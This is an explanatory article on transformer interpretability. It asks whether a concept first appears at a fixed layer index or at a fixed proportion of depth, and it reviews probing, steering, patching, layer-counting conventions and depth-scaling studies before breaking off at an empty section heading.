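# Do concepts appear at a fixed layer in every transformer? The fixed-complexity hypothesis and the evidence for architectural universals

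## What does it mean to say that a concept appears at a layer?

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. They predict the next word, or fragment of a word, by passing the text through a stack of layers in a fixed order. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, often report that a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness appears at a particular layer, and sometimes they report the same layer number for several models. One interpretation is that the number measures how much processing a concept needs before any transformer can represent it. Testing that idea requires a definition of "appears at a layer", and researchers use several.

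### Layers and the residual stream

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. From then on, the model keeps one running vector per token, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "Peace" can pick up something from "Nobel" one place earlier. A feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts take the stream as their input and add their output back into it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the update for one token as

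r(l+1) = r(l) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

where r(0) is the embedding. After the last layer, an output matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads (the units that work in parallel within attention) delete information, perhaps because space in the stream is scarce. A component can also directly use the output of a much earlier one, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats the model as a graph with connections between layers that are not neighbours.

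A concept that a researcher can read at layer 20 may have entered the stream at layer 9 and stayed, so finding it at a layer doesn't show that it was computed there. The order of layers still limits where a concept can first appear. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The neuron has to come after the head, but in a deep model it could be anywhere further up.

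### Finding a concept by reading activations

Researchers usually start with two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, and record the residual stream vector at every layer for each text. They then train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to tell the two sets apart using these vectors. A linear probe amounts to a direction w in the residual stream's space. It scores a vector h by the dot product w·h, and texts with the concept should score higher. Training one probe per layer and testing each on new texts gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

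The difference of means gives a direction without any training:

d(l) = μ₁(l) − μ₀(l)

Here μ₁(l) is the average stream vector at layer l over texts with the concept, and μ₀(l) is the average over texts without it. The difference between these means is not always the direction that classifies best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare it with the classical discriminant, which is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ describes how widely examples spread within each class. Unlike the mean difference, the discriminant gives less weight to directions in which the examples are noisy.

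Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to pick a concept in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of one layer as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), the encoder turns an activation h into a code z = f(W_e h + b_e), and the decoder rebuilds h as g(W_d z + b_d). The code z is much longer than h, and nearly all of its entries are zero for any one input. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) applies a separate autoencoder to the output of every layer in three models; those for GPT-2 have about 32,000 features for a stream of 768 dimensions. Because each layer has its own set of features, researchers have to match features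 between layers before they can say that the same one is present at layers 8 and 9.

These results show that information can be read from a layer. But "a probe is an association test", as *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) puts it, and successful decoding does not show that the model needs that layer. It may not even show that the model has computed anything. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports probes that predict, from the prompt alone, how uncertain a model's answer will be. For factual questions, the signal passed the threshold at 5% of depth, in layer 1 or 2, in nine of eleven cases. But in nine of the eleven, the probe at that layer did no better than a baseline that only counted the words in the prompt. Such an early onset may only mean that some questions contain words that predict uncertainty.

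Whether a concept counts as present at a layer also depends on which tokens are probed. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), a linear probe for a binary property at layer 8 of GPT-OSS-20B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on token positions chosen with the study's own measure, and 0.72 on random positions. With a threshold of 0.75, the property would count as present at that layer only when the chosen positions were used.

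### Finding a concept by intervening

Steering adds a concept direction to the stream while the model runs. Sadeghi and Becker replace h with h + a‖h‖w, where w has length one and a sets the strength, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. A positive result shows that adding w at that layer changes the output, but it leaves open whether the model relies on w without steering.

The best direction or layer for reading a concept with a probe is often not the best for steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, holding the side effect on unrelated text fixed so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that the best layers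 also differ in three models that handle sound and images as well as text. The best layer for a probe ranged from 29% of the way through the network to the very end, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%.

Sometimes steering at a single layer is not enough. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 because probes were close to their best there, but steering at a single layer left behaviour unchanged. The effect was visible at the target layer but faded within a few layers, and it reached the output only with steering over a range of layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise steers over a block of five layers because the causal effect was spread over neighbouring layers, so reducing that block to one layer number involves interpretation.

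Activation patching comes closest to testing what the model itself uses. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activations at one place with the saved ones. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that place carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every layer shows where that information affects the model's answer.

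Copying activations from a run with the right behaviour into a corrupted run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the original activations are *necessary* to maintain it. The two tests can give different layers. If an output needs both A and B, restoring only A in the corrupted run does not recover the output, but corrupting only A in the intact run breaks it. A sufficiency test may also point to a layer well after the one where the computation began, because a late component's saved activations can already contain the results of earlier layers. Backup components complicate the necessity test, since they can partly take over when a researcher disables the main one. Every patching result holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

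### Onset layer and peak layer

A layer's index is its position counted from the input, and its relative depth is that index divided by the total number of layers. The onset layer is the first layer at which a measure reaches a stated threshold, and the peak layer is where the measure is highest. For example, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) sets the onset at the first layer with a probe accuracy of at least 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. The measure can also be causal, such as the effect of steering.

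An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. Take a model with 32 layers, counted from 1, and a probe for a yes-or-no concept with these accuracies on 100 test texts:

| Layer | 1 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

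Between the listed layers the curve rises smoothly up to layer 20 and falls smoothly after it. Where does the concept appear?

| Rule | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| First accuracy of at least 0.60 | 9 | 0.281 |
| First accuracy of at least 0.75 | 12 | 0.375 |
| First accuracy of at least 95% of the peak | 16 | 0.500 |
| First accuracy within one standard error of the peak | 18 | 0.563 |
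| Highest accuracy | 20 | 0.625 |

These rules are all valid, but they measure different things. The onset at layer 9 marks the first usable trace of the concept, and the peak at layer 20 marks where a linear classifier reads it best, which is what someone building a monitor would want to know. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reports the peak together with the 95% range and the one-standard-error layer so that readers don't rely too heavily on a single maximum. This matters more when the curve is flat or the peak is unstable. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) adds a centre of mass, the average layer index weighted by accuracy. For the invented curve it falls at about layer 18, but a completely flat curve would give 16.5, so it barely changes when the onset does. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, regards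 any "best layer" as a snapshot of a longer process, and one of his rules locates where a concept enters by how fast the two classes are separating. Concepts may also form over several regions of depth, which no single number can express.

Two researchers with the same data could reach opposite conclusions about whether layer numbers agree across models if they use different rules. Suppose a second model has 64 layers, with the onset again at layer 9 and the peak at layer 40. The concept appears at the same layer index in both models if we use the onset, but at the same relative depth, 0.625, if we use the peak.

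Real measurements can disagree by more than those in the invented example. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, on prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". He used a small nonlinear probe and the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer. The onset was layer 1 by the probe, with a threshold of 50% correct, and layer 19 by the lens, with a threshold of 10%. Steering had no effect at the middle layer and worked only at late layers, where the lens could also read the answer. Billa concludes that the information is present early in a form that the output matrix cannot use. That may be right, but a nonlinear probe with enough examples might also learn for itself that Thursday follows Wednesday, and the early onset would then be partly due to the probe's own learning.

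### Counting conventions

Even with the rule fixed, the same vector can have different layer numbers, depending on how layers are counted. Many researchers run open models with software from the company Hugging Face. Its documentation page *Model outputs* describes a list of hidden states that contains the embedding output followed by one entry per layer. A model with 32 layers therefore returns 33 entries, and entry 0 is the embedding output. The interpretability library TransformerLens numbers its layers, or blocks, from 0. In the invented example, the onset vector is entry 9 in the Hugging Face list and the output of block 8 in TransformerLens, where it is also the input to block 9. Henry drops the embedding and counts from 0, so he would call it layer 8.

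The layer at which a concept appears also depends on where within each layer a study reads the activations. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists three points for reading the residual stream: before attention, after attention, and after the MLP. Some studies also probe the separate outputs of attention and the MLP, which contain only what that component adds to the stream. A concept added at layer 9 can therefore still be detectable in the residual stream at layer 15 but absent from the outputs of layer 15's attention and MLP.

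It is easy to make indexing mistakes. A comment in the TransformerLens source code, shown in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), calls keeping track of indexes and dimensions the "biggest footgun and source of bugs". One figure in *Stories in Space* shows steering at layer 8 but is labeled layer 9 in its title, and a note explains that the title's indexes are off by one.

The problem remains with relative depth, because researchers divide by different totals. Reblitz-Richardson divides by the number of layers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) divides by the number of hidden states the model returns, and *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* numbers the layers from 0 and divides by one less than the number of layers. The onset in the invented example would be 0.281, 0.273 or 0.258, depending on the method. In a model with 12 layers, a shift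 of one layer changes the relative depth by 0.083.

Sadeghi and Becker compare layer 14 of 32 with layer 21 of 48. Under their stated convention of counting from 0, both layers are at a relative depth of 0.4375. But they read the stream after each of these layers, when 15 and 22 layers have run, and counting that way gives depths of 0.469 and 0.458. This difference doesn't matter for their purposes, but it would in a study whose whole finding was that two models agree to within a layer.

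## What does the fixed-complexity hypothesis claim, and what does it predict?

The fixed-complexity hypothesis gives a reason why the layer number itself might agree between models. The argument has four steps:

1. A model builds a complex concept out of simpler ones, which it has to compute first.
2. Each layer can do only a limited amount of work in sequence.
3. A concept therefore needs a minimum number of layers before it can exist. That number is its representational complexity.
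4. The concept appears at that layer in every transformer, however many layers follow.

The fixed-index hypothesis is Step 4 taken alone as a claim about location. It predicts that if sarcasm needs twelve layers of processing, it should first appear at layer 12 in both a 32-layer model and an 80-layer model, and a ten-layer model should not represent it at all.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument as a theory. The closest published idea is "Concept Depth", which Jin, Yu and colleagues propose in *Exploring Concept Depth*. They argue that "more complex concepts are typically acquired in deeper layers", and probe several families of models on factual, emotional and inferential tasks, which they rank in that order of complexity. Their idea doesn't require a concept to appear at a particular layer number. It would hold if inference appeared at layer 12 in every model, and also if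 it appeared at later layers in deeper models. *LayerTracer* (2026) reports evidence against fixed layer numbers. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the task-related signal always rose sharply in the second half of the network, "rather than being anchored to fixed absolute layer indices". The fixed-complexity hypothesis is therefore best treated as one interpretation of the cases where layer numbers do agree.

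### The argument from sequential computation

The case for a minimum number of layers is strong. A transformer runs each layer once per token, and information only moves upwards through the layers. A result from layer 20 can reach layer 21, at the same token or a later one, but not layer 5 directly. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that the only way back is through the text the model writes, where each output token enters again at the bottom. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can take between one token and the next.

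They also estimate how much sequential work fits into one layer. They break the network down into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and count the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding D numbers takes about log₂ D steps, because the network can add many pairs at the same time. The sequential depth of one layer is then of the order

log T + log D

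where T is the number of tokens and D the width of the residual stream. A network of L layers has at most L times that. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the upper bounds range from 4,490 steps in the smallest model they calculate to 11,662 in the largest.

The work per layer is bounded, but a layer is not quite the same unit in every model. Wider models can do slightly more sequential steps per layer, and so can any model given a longer text. This is a minor problem for the hypothesis because the number of steps grows only logarithmically, so doubling the width adds just one step to each sum.

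### Tasks that need a minimum number of layers

Induction heads are the best-known example of a computation that takes more than one layer. If B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B the next time A appears. In the usual construction, an attention head in one layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. When A appears again, a head in a later layer attends to a position where the record is A and copies the token at that position into the prediction. The later head uses the record the earlier one writes, so the two heads can't be in the same layer.

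*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a single layer can solve this task only if it is very large. In the proof, Alice holds a list of bits and Bob knows which bit the model must output. In one attention layer, Alice's tokens affect the answer only through a weighted sum for each head, which she could send to Bob as a message. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so the message must be long enough to carry the entire list. The number of heads times the width times the numerical precision therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the width can stay constant, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

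Similar results exist for deeper networks. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) considers a task in which the model applies L functions in sequence, each to the result of the previous one. A transformer with L layers needs a number of parameters that grows as a power of the input length, while one with L + 1 layers needs far fewer.

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, compare such a proof with trained models. The task is to check whether a string has a given number of alternating blocks ("aabbba" has three). For transformers with limited numerical precision and no information about token positions, they prove that k layers are enough for k + 2 blocks but not for k + 3. They then trained models with one to ten layers. Five blocks should require three layers, and the results matched, with accuracy of 11% for one layer, 51% for two and 100% for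 three. The agreement was weaker for twelve blocks, where ten layers should be enough but the trained model reached 62%.

*Selective Induction Heads* (2025) tested transformers on a task in which the next symbol depends on an earlier one, and the model has to infer from the text how far back that symbol is. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads tested, but three-layer models succeeded. Adding more layers brought no improvement.

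It would be tempting to conclude that every concept has its own number. But the minimum also depends on the length of the input, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show with a task that resembles following five cups while someone shuffles them. The model reads a sequence of rearrangements and has to give their combined effect after each one. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers and recorded the longest sequence n that each depth d could handle with 95% accuracy. The fit was

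d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

This means about 13 layers for 64 rearrangements and 23 for 256. The theoretical claim that no fixed depth works for every length depends on a conjecture from complexity theory, but the measured trend does not. If "where the cups are now" counts as a concept, the earliest layer where it can appear depends on the length of the text.

Width also matters, but less. In a second fit from the same experiments, doubling the width of a six-layer model raised the manageable length from about 23 to 30 rearrangements.

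We also can't find the minimum number of layers by counting the steps a person would take. Yang and his co-authors cite a proof, which again depends on a conjecture, that a transformer can follow a chain of k induction-style lookups with a number of layers proportional to log k, because it can join short stretches of the chain in parallel and then join the results. A depth that looks necessary may also only reflect the best design known at the time. Researchers had a three-layer design, with one head in each layer, for predicting a symbol from any fixed number of preceding ones. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) then proved that two layers are enough.

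All these tasks have exact rules. No comparable proof exists for sentiment, truthfulness or deception, and it isn't clear what would count as computing those concepts correctly.

### From a lower bound to a location

Suppose a concept needs at least twelve layers. It can't appear at layer 11, but it could appear at layer 13 or layer 60. To predict a fixed layer, we must also assume that training places a concept at the earliest layer where it can exist.

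This premise has some merit. A concept that is ready at layer 12 of 80 is available to the 68 layers above it, so a model that computes it early can do more with it. But training only rewards the final prediction. If no layer before layer 50 uses the concept, computing it at layer 12 brings no benefit, and keeping it in the residual stream until then takes up space.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, provide a test using a task with a known number of steps. They invented pairs of languages with four-level grammars that share the upper, more abstract levels but have different rules and symbols below. The best possible way to predict the next word is an algorithm called belief propagation, which here takes seven steps in sequence, working up from the words to the abstract levels and then back down to the next word. The vectors for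 a sentence and its translation should therefore be most similar halfway through, when the calculation reaches the levels that both languages share.

Doshi and colleagues found that transformers "stretch" the calculation over all the available layers, though predictions would suffer below a minimum depth. If each step had its own layer number, the similarity would instead peak at the same layer in a deeper transformer, and the extra layers would come after the calculation was finished. The finding is good evidence that a calculation can need a minimum depth without its steps happening at fixed layers. The study doesn't measure where a single concept starts, since it compares whole sentences, and the profiles at different depths agree only in their general shape.

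The same experiments also show that the number of steps can depend on the training data. The invented grammars always have the same tree shape, which allows a five-step shortcut. Models with the same architecture, but trained without sentences that mix the two languages, came close to this shortcut, and similarity then peaked near the end of the network instead of the middle. So even a model that placed every step as early as possible might put the same abstract content at a different layer after different training.

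Computation can also spread over more layers than it needs. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses a network made only of linear layers, where a single layer could compute the same function as the whole stack. Abstraction, by the paper's measure, still changes gradually from layer to layer. This result follows partly from an assumption that all layers contribute equally throughout training, so it shows that computation can spread this way but doesn't show that it must in transformers.

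### The rival hypotheses as formulas

Let o be the onset layer of a concept and L the total number of layers. The fixed-index hypothesis is

o = k

where k may differ between concepts but not between models. If this held when the architecture changed and the data and training did not, k would be an architectural universal.

The proportional-depth hypothesis is

o = αL

with the same fraction α in every model. It has more published support. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fitted linear maps between the residual streams of a shallow and a deep model, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) similarly suggests that the size of a model mainly determines the "resolution" of its computation, with small models taking coarser steps through the same process.

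A mixture of the two is also possible:

o = k + αL

For example, models might need a fixed number of layers to combine pieces of words into words, then spread the rest of the computation over the remaining layers. Here k is only the fixed part of the onset. The onset is at a fixed layer index if α is zero, and at a fixed proportion of the model's depth if k is zero.

The shared-order hypothesis requires only that if concept A appears before concept B in one model, it does so in the others. It does not predict o for any single concept. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations* (2025) reports that independently trained models "go through a similar sequence of intermediate representations". The agreement is looser for individual concepts. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) cites a median rank correlation of 0.404 between the orders in different architectures. If this is Kendall's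 τ and there are no ties, about 70% of concept pairs come in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

Finally, there may be no regularity at all. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of program code and found that the same concepts had their own circuits in both, but in different places. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used probes to distinguish tests from real use. In Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the probe worked best at 96% and 97% of depth. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, it worked best at 2% and 3%, in the first few layers. This shift is inconsistent with both a fixed index and a fixed proportion, though a peak so close to the input may reflect the wording of the prompts more than any concept.

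### The depth exponent

One number can summarise how an onset changes with depth. The depth exponent is the slope b in

log o = a + b log L

A fixed index gives b = 0 and a fixed proportion gives b = 1. With only two models, the slope is

b = log(o₂/o₁) / log(L₂/L₁)

If a concept's onset is layer 12 in a 32-layer model and layer 19 in an 80-layer model, b is about 0.5, halfway between the two hypotheses' predictions.

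The mixed formula doesn't have a single exponent. Its slope at a given depth is αL/(k + αL), which rises towards 1 as models get deeper, because the fixed part becomes a smaller share of the total. The same formula could therefore look close to a fixed index in a study of shallow models and close to a fixed proportion in a study of deep ones. If b is negative, the concept moves towards the input in deeper models.

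The exponent b should come with a measure of how well the line fits, because onsets scattered at random can also give a slope of 0. When onsets are early, b is also sensitive to whether we count layers from 0 or 1. For example, onsets at layer 2 of 32 and layer 5 of 80 give b = 1 if we count from 1. If we count from 0, the same onsets are at layers 1 and 4, and b is about 1.5.

### A concept at layer 12 of 32

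Suppose a concept has its onset at layer 12 in a 32-layer model, a relative depth of 0.375. The table shows where the concept should appear in other models. For the mixed formula, it assumes k = 6 and α = 0.1875, which also gives layer 12 in a 32-layer model.

| Hypothesis | 16 layers | 28 layers | 32 layers | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed index, o = 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed proportion, o = 0.375L | 6 | 10.5 | 12 | 30 |
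| Mixed, o = 6 + 0.1875L | 9 | 11.25 | 12 | 21 |

The hypotheses are easy to tell apart in the 80-layer model, where the predictions for a fixed index and a fixed proportion are 18 layers apart. In the 16-layer model, the gap is six layers. In the 28-layer model, it is only one and a half layers, with the mixed formula's prediction in between, and changing the probe threshold can shift the result by more than that.

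A comparison of models with 28 and 32 layers is weak evidence for either hypothesis, because an error of one layer in the onset can move the exponent b most of the way from one hypothesis's prediction to the other's. If the onset in the 32-layer model is layer 12, b is 0 when the onset in the 28-layer model is also layer 12, 0.65 when it is layer 11, and 1.37 when it is layer 10. Between models of 32 and 80 layers, an error of one layer in the deeper model changes b by less than 0.1.

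Many popular open models have between 26 and 32 layers, which makes it hard to tell a fixed layer index from a fixed fraction of depth. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) looked for the layer that best reveals whether a model's answer is correct, and reports "layer universality" at roughly 65–70% of depth. The best layer was 18 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, 18 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 21 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. These three results fit a fixed index of about 19 just as well. But if the signal needed 19 layers, it couldn't appear in Llama-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers and did best at layer 9.

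This is weaker evidence for a fixed proportion than it looks. The shallowest layers tested were at 60% of depth, so the best layers had to fall in the last 40% of every model. These layers are also only the peaks, and the onset may come much earlier. It could still be at the same layer index in every model.

### Same location and same abstraction

The fixed-index hypothesis concerns where a concept first appears. It does not imply that layer 12 represents the world at the same level of abstraction in every model. The hypothesis could be true of many concepts even if layer 12 also contained much other information, at different levels of abstraction in different models.

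Representational complexity also differs from abstraction. Following the cups takes more layers when there are more shuffles, but the position of the cups is no more abstract after 256 shuffles than after 64. Sentiment is fairly abstract, yet much of it can be read from the embedding of a word such as "terrible". *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) defines the complexity of a feature in an image network by how much computation the network needs before the feature is easy to extract. With a definition like this, researchers can test whether abstract features are also complex. Jin and colleagues rank their concepts by abstraction and treat this as a ranking of complexity, so they assume that more abstract concepts are more complex.

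Abstraction also doesn't have to rise steadily with depth. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) found that in a larger model, abstract relations became easier to read with depth at first, then harder, then easier again. Abstract relations can therefore be similarly easy to read at two distant layers of the same model, so it is risky to infer the level of abstraction from the layer number alone.

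A direct test would compare the representations themselves. Henry predicts that when a concept forms in both an early and a late region, the early version in one model will resemble the early version in another more than it resembles the late version. He leaves the prediction open because a match might only show that early layers resemble each other whatever concept they represent. Ruling that out requires a comparison with unrelated concepts at the same depths.

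## Do deeper models add new steps or spread out the same ones?

Suppose a company trains a 24-layer model and a 48-layer model on the same text. The deeper model could use its first 24 layers to do everything the shallower one does, and the rest for additional steps. A concept with its onset at layer 12 in the shallower model would then also have its onset at layer 12 in the deeper one. Or the deeper model could do the same work in smaller steps, which would move the onset to about layer 24. The fixed-complexity hypothesis requires the first outcome, at least up to the layer where the concept appears.

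### Three ways to use extra layers

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model could use its layers.

In *compositional assembly*, each layer builds more abstract features from those in earlier layers, and a deeper model reaches levels of abstraction that a shallower one can't. Two models of different depths should then have similar representations at the same layer index, up to the shallower model's last layer. This is the fixed-index hypothesis applied to the whole residual stream.

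In *procedural assembly*, the layers follow a smooth path from the input to the prediction, much as a computer simulates a planet's orbit by moving the planet a short distance at a time. A deeper model follows the same path in shorter, more accurate steps, so a concept that forms 40% of the way along the path should appear 40% of the way through the layers in every model.

In *ensemble averaging*, many layers do nearly the same job, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel when the residual stream adds up the outputs. Extra layers improve the average without adding a step. A concept would then build up gradually, with no natural point at which it first appears. If each of L layers contributes 1/L of the final signal, the signal passes any given threshold at the same relative depth in every model.

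So two of the three regimes favour a fixed proportion.

### How far each layer moves the stream

To find out which regime real models are in, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between a token's vector before and after each layer. They ran about two million tokens of web text through models from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the vector by nearly 90°, while a typical layer in between turned it by about 26°.

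Under compositional assembly, the vectors of simple inputs should stop turning early, because those inputs need only the lower levels. Only 0.4% of tokens did this, and each one that Liu and colleagues checked was the first token of a document, with no earlier text to process. For the other 99.6%, the turning was spread about evenly over the middle layers.

That is good evidence against the idea that processing stops at a different level for each input. It is weaker evidence about individual concepts, because a token's vector holds many of them. The representation of sentiment could be complete at layer 9 while later layers keep changing the vector's direction to predict the next word.

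Across models, the mean angle per middle layer fell roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, so the total turning stayed about the same. By layer 12, a 24-layer model has done about half of its turning and a 48-layer model about a quarter. If a concept needs a certain amount of turning before it exists, it should appear at a fixed proportion of depth rather than at a fixed layer index.

Part of this could happen simply because each layer adds its output to the stream. The stream usually gets longer as layers add to it, so a new output of the same size turns it less. But if each layer added an output of equal length at right angles to the stream, the angle at layer l would be arctan(1/√l). It would drop from 45° at the first layer to about 12° at the 24th, and the mean angle in a model with L layers would fall only as 1/√L. Pythia's angles vary less from layer to layer than this, and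 their mean falls faster as models get deeper.

Pythia's deeper models are mostly wider too, so depth may not be the only cause of the smaller angles. The angle also shows only how far a layer turns the vector, not what the layer adds. A concept direction is one among hundreds or thousands, so a layer could add a new concept while barely turning the vector. Liu and colleagues derived that representations should match at the same index, but they tested this by measuring the size of the updates and did not compare the representations directly.

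The first and last layers are an exception. They turned the vector by similarly large angles in Pythia models of every depth, and Liu and colleagues suggest that these layers' functions may not depend on the model's depth. If so, a concept that the first layer can compute from a word and its neighbours might well appear at layer 1 in every model. The last layer doesn't support a fixed index, because it is layer 12 in one model and layer 32 in another. Its function may instead be tied to its distance from the output.

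In the mixed formula, o = k + αL, these measurements suggest that k is about one layer, though it may vary between model families. In Meta's OPT models, the last layer did not turn the vector by a large angle on average, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the last few layers together perform a fixed function in these models.

### Loss and depth

Depth also affects a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to 203 results from the Chinchilla experiments, in which DeepMind trained language models of many sizes:

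loss = A/m^α + B/L^β + C/D^γ + E

Here m is the width of the model, L the number of layers and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The fit gave β = 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that is due to limited depth. When they left the first and last layers out of the count, β was 1.1 ± 0.2. (This exponent describes the loss. It is unrelated to the depth exponent b, which describes where a concept appears.)

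Ensemble averaging predicts an exponent near 1. If each of L layers supplies 1/L of the answer, its error is also on the order of 1/L. Independent errors partly cancel, so L of them add up to about √L × 1/L = 1/√L. Near the best possible prediction, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the added loss scales as 1/L, which is an exponent of 1.

The same reasoning gives a different result for procedural assembly. When a network approximates a smooth path with straight steps, each step is off by about 1/L². The total error is then about √L × 1/L² = 1/L^1.5, and the loss falls as 1/L³.

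Liu and colleagues checked both results by training small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a network of 128 layers. When all the layers of the larger network had the same weights, so that its path was smooth, β approached 3 by the end of training. When each layer had its own random weights, β stayed near 1. The updates of neighbouring layers in real models also point in largely unrelated directions, which doesn't fit a smooth path. But a β near 1 doesn't by itself rule out a smooth path, because the smooth case also gave that value when training was incomplete, and networks that had to imitate very confident predictions took much longer to train.

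The exponent can't rule out compositional assembly, because that regime has no characteristic exponent. How fast the loss falls would depend on the data. If each level of abstraction helped a little less than the one before, the loss could also fall roughly as 1/L.

Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker kind of composition, in which groups of layers do different things and the averaging happens within each group. Their example is Pythia-12B completing the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and then restored one hidden state at a time. The states that brought the answer back fell into two groups, an earlier one that retrieves information about the Space Needle and a later one that extracts the city.

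If a deeper model has the same groups of layers but more layers in each, the second group starts proportionally later. A concept that forms in that group would then appear at a later layer, even though its place in the order of steps is unchanged. This is a plausible mechanism for the proportional-depth hypothesis, and it doesn't require all layers to be interchangeable.

### Matching a shallow model to a deeper one

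Csordás, Manning and Potts made the more direct comparison in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They took two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map f to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller model's stream on the same text. The relative error for layer m of the small model and layer l of the large one is

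‖h(l) − f(g(m))‖ / ‖h(l)‖

where g is the small model's stream and h the large model's. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction.

When the small model's layers were used to predict the large model's, errors were lowest along a diagonal that pairs layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 of 28 and layer 24 of 48. If the larger model had taken the same steps at the same layer numbers and then added new ones, layer 14 of the small model would have best predicted layer 14 of the large one, and nothing in the small model would have corresponded to the large model's last 20 layers. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, but the diagonal was clear. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is mostly a "stretched out" version of the smaller one.

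This is stronger evidence than the angles because it compares what the layers contain. But it comes from only one pair of models in one family, and the 14B model is wider as well as deeper. Other researchers have since compared different families, using the texts that lie nearest to each other at each layer. The maps also predict the whole residual stream at once, so the average error would hardly change if a few concepts kept their layer numbers while most of the stream's content spread over more layers.

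A second result from Qwen 2.5 gives limited support to the same conclusion. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, estimated how many layers do a meaningful share of the computation in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had more of these layers, but the proportion stayed stable. Deeper models therefore don't finish after a fixed number of layers and leave the rest idle. However, the stable proportion doesn't show whether the additional working layers take new steps or smaller ones.

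### When extra depth does add a step

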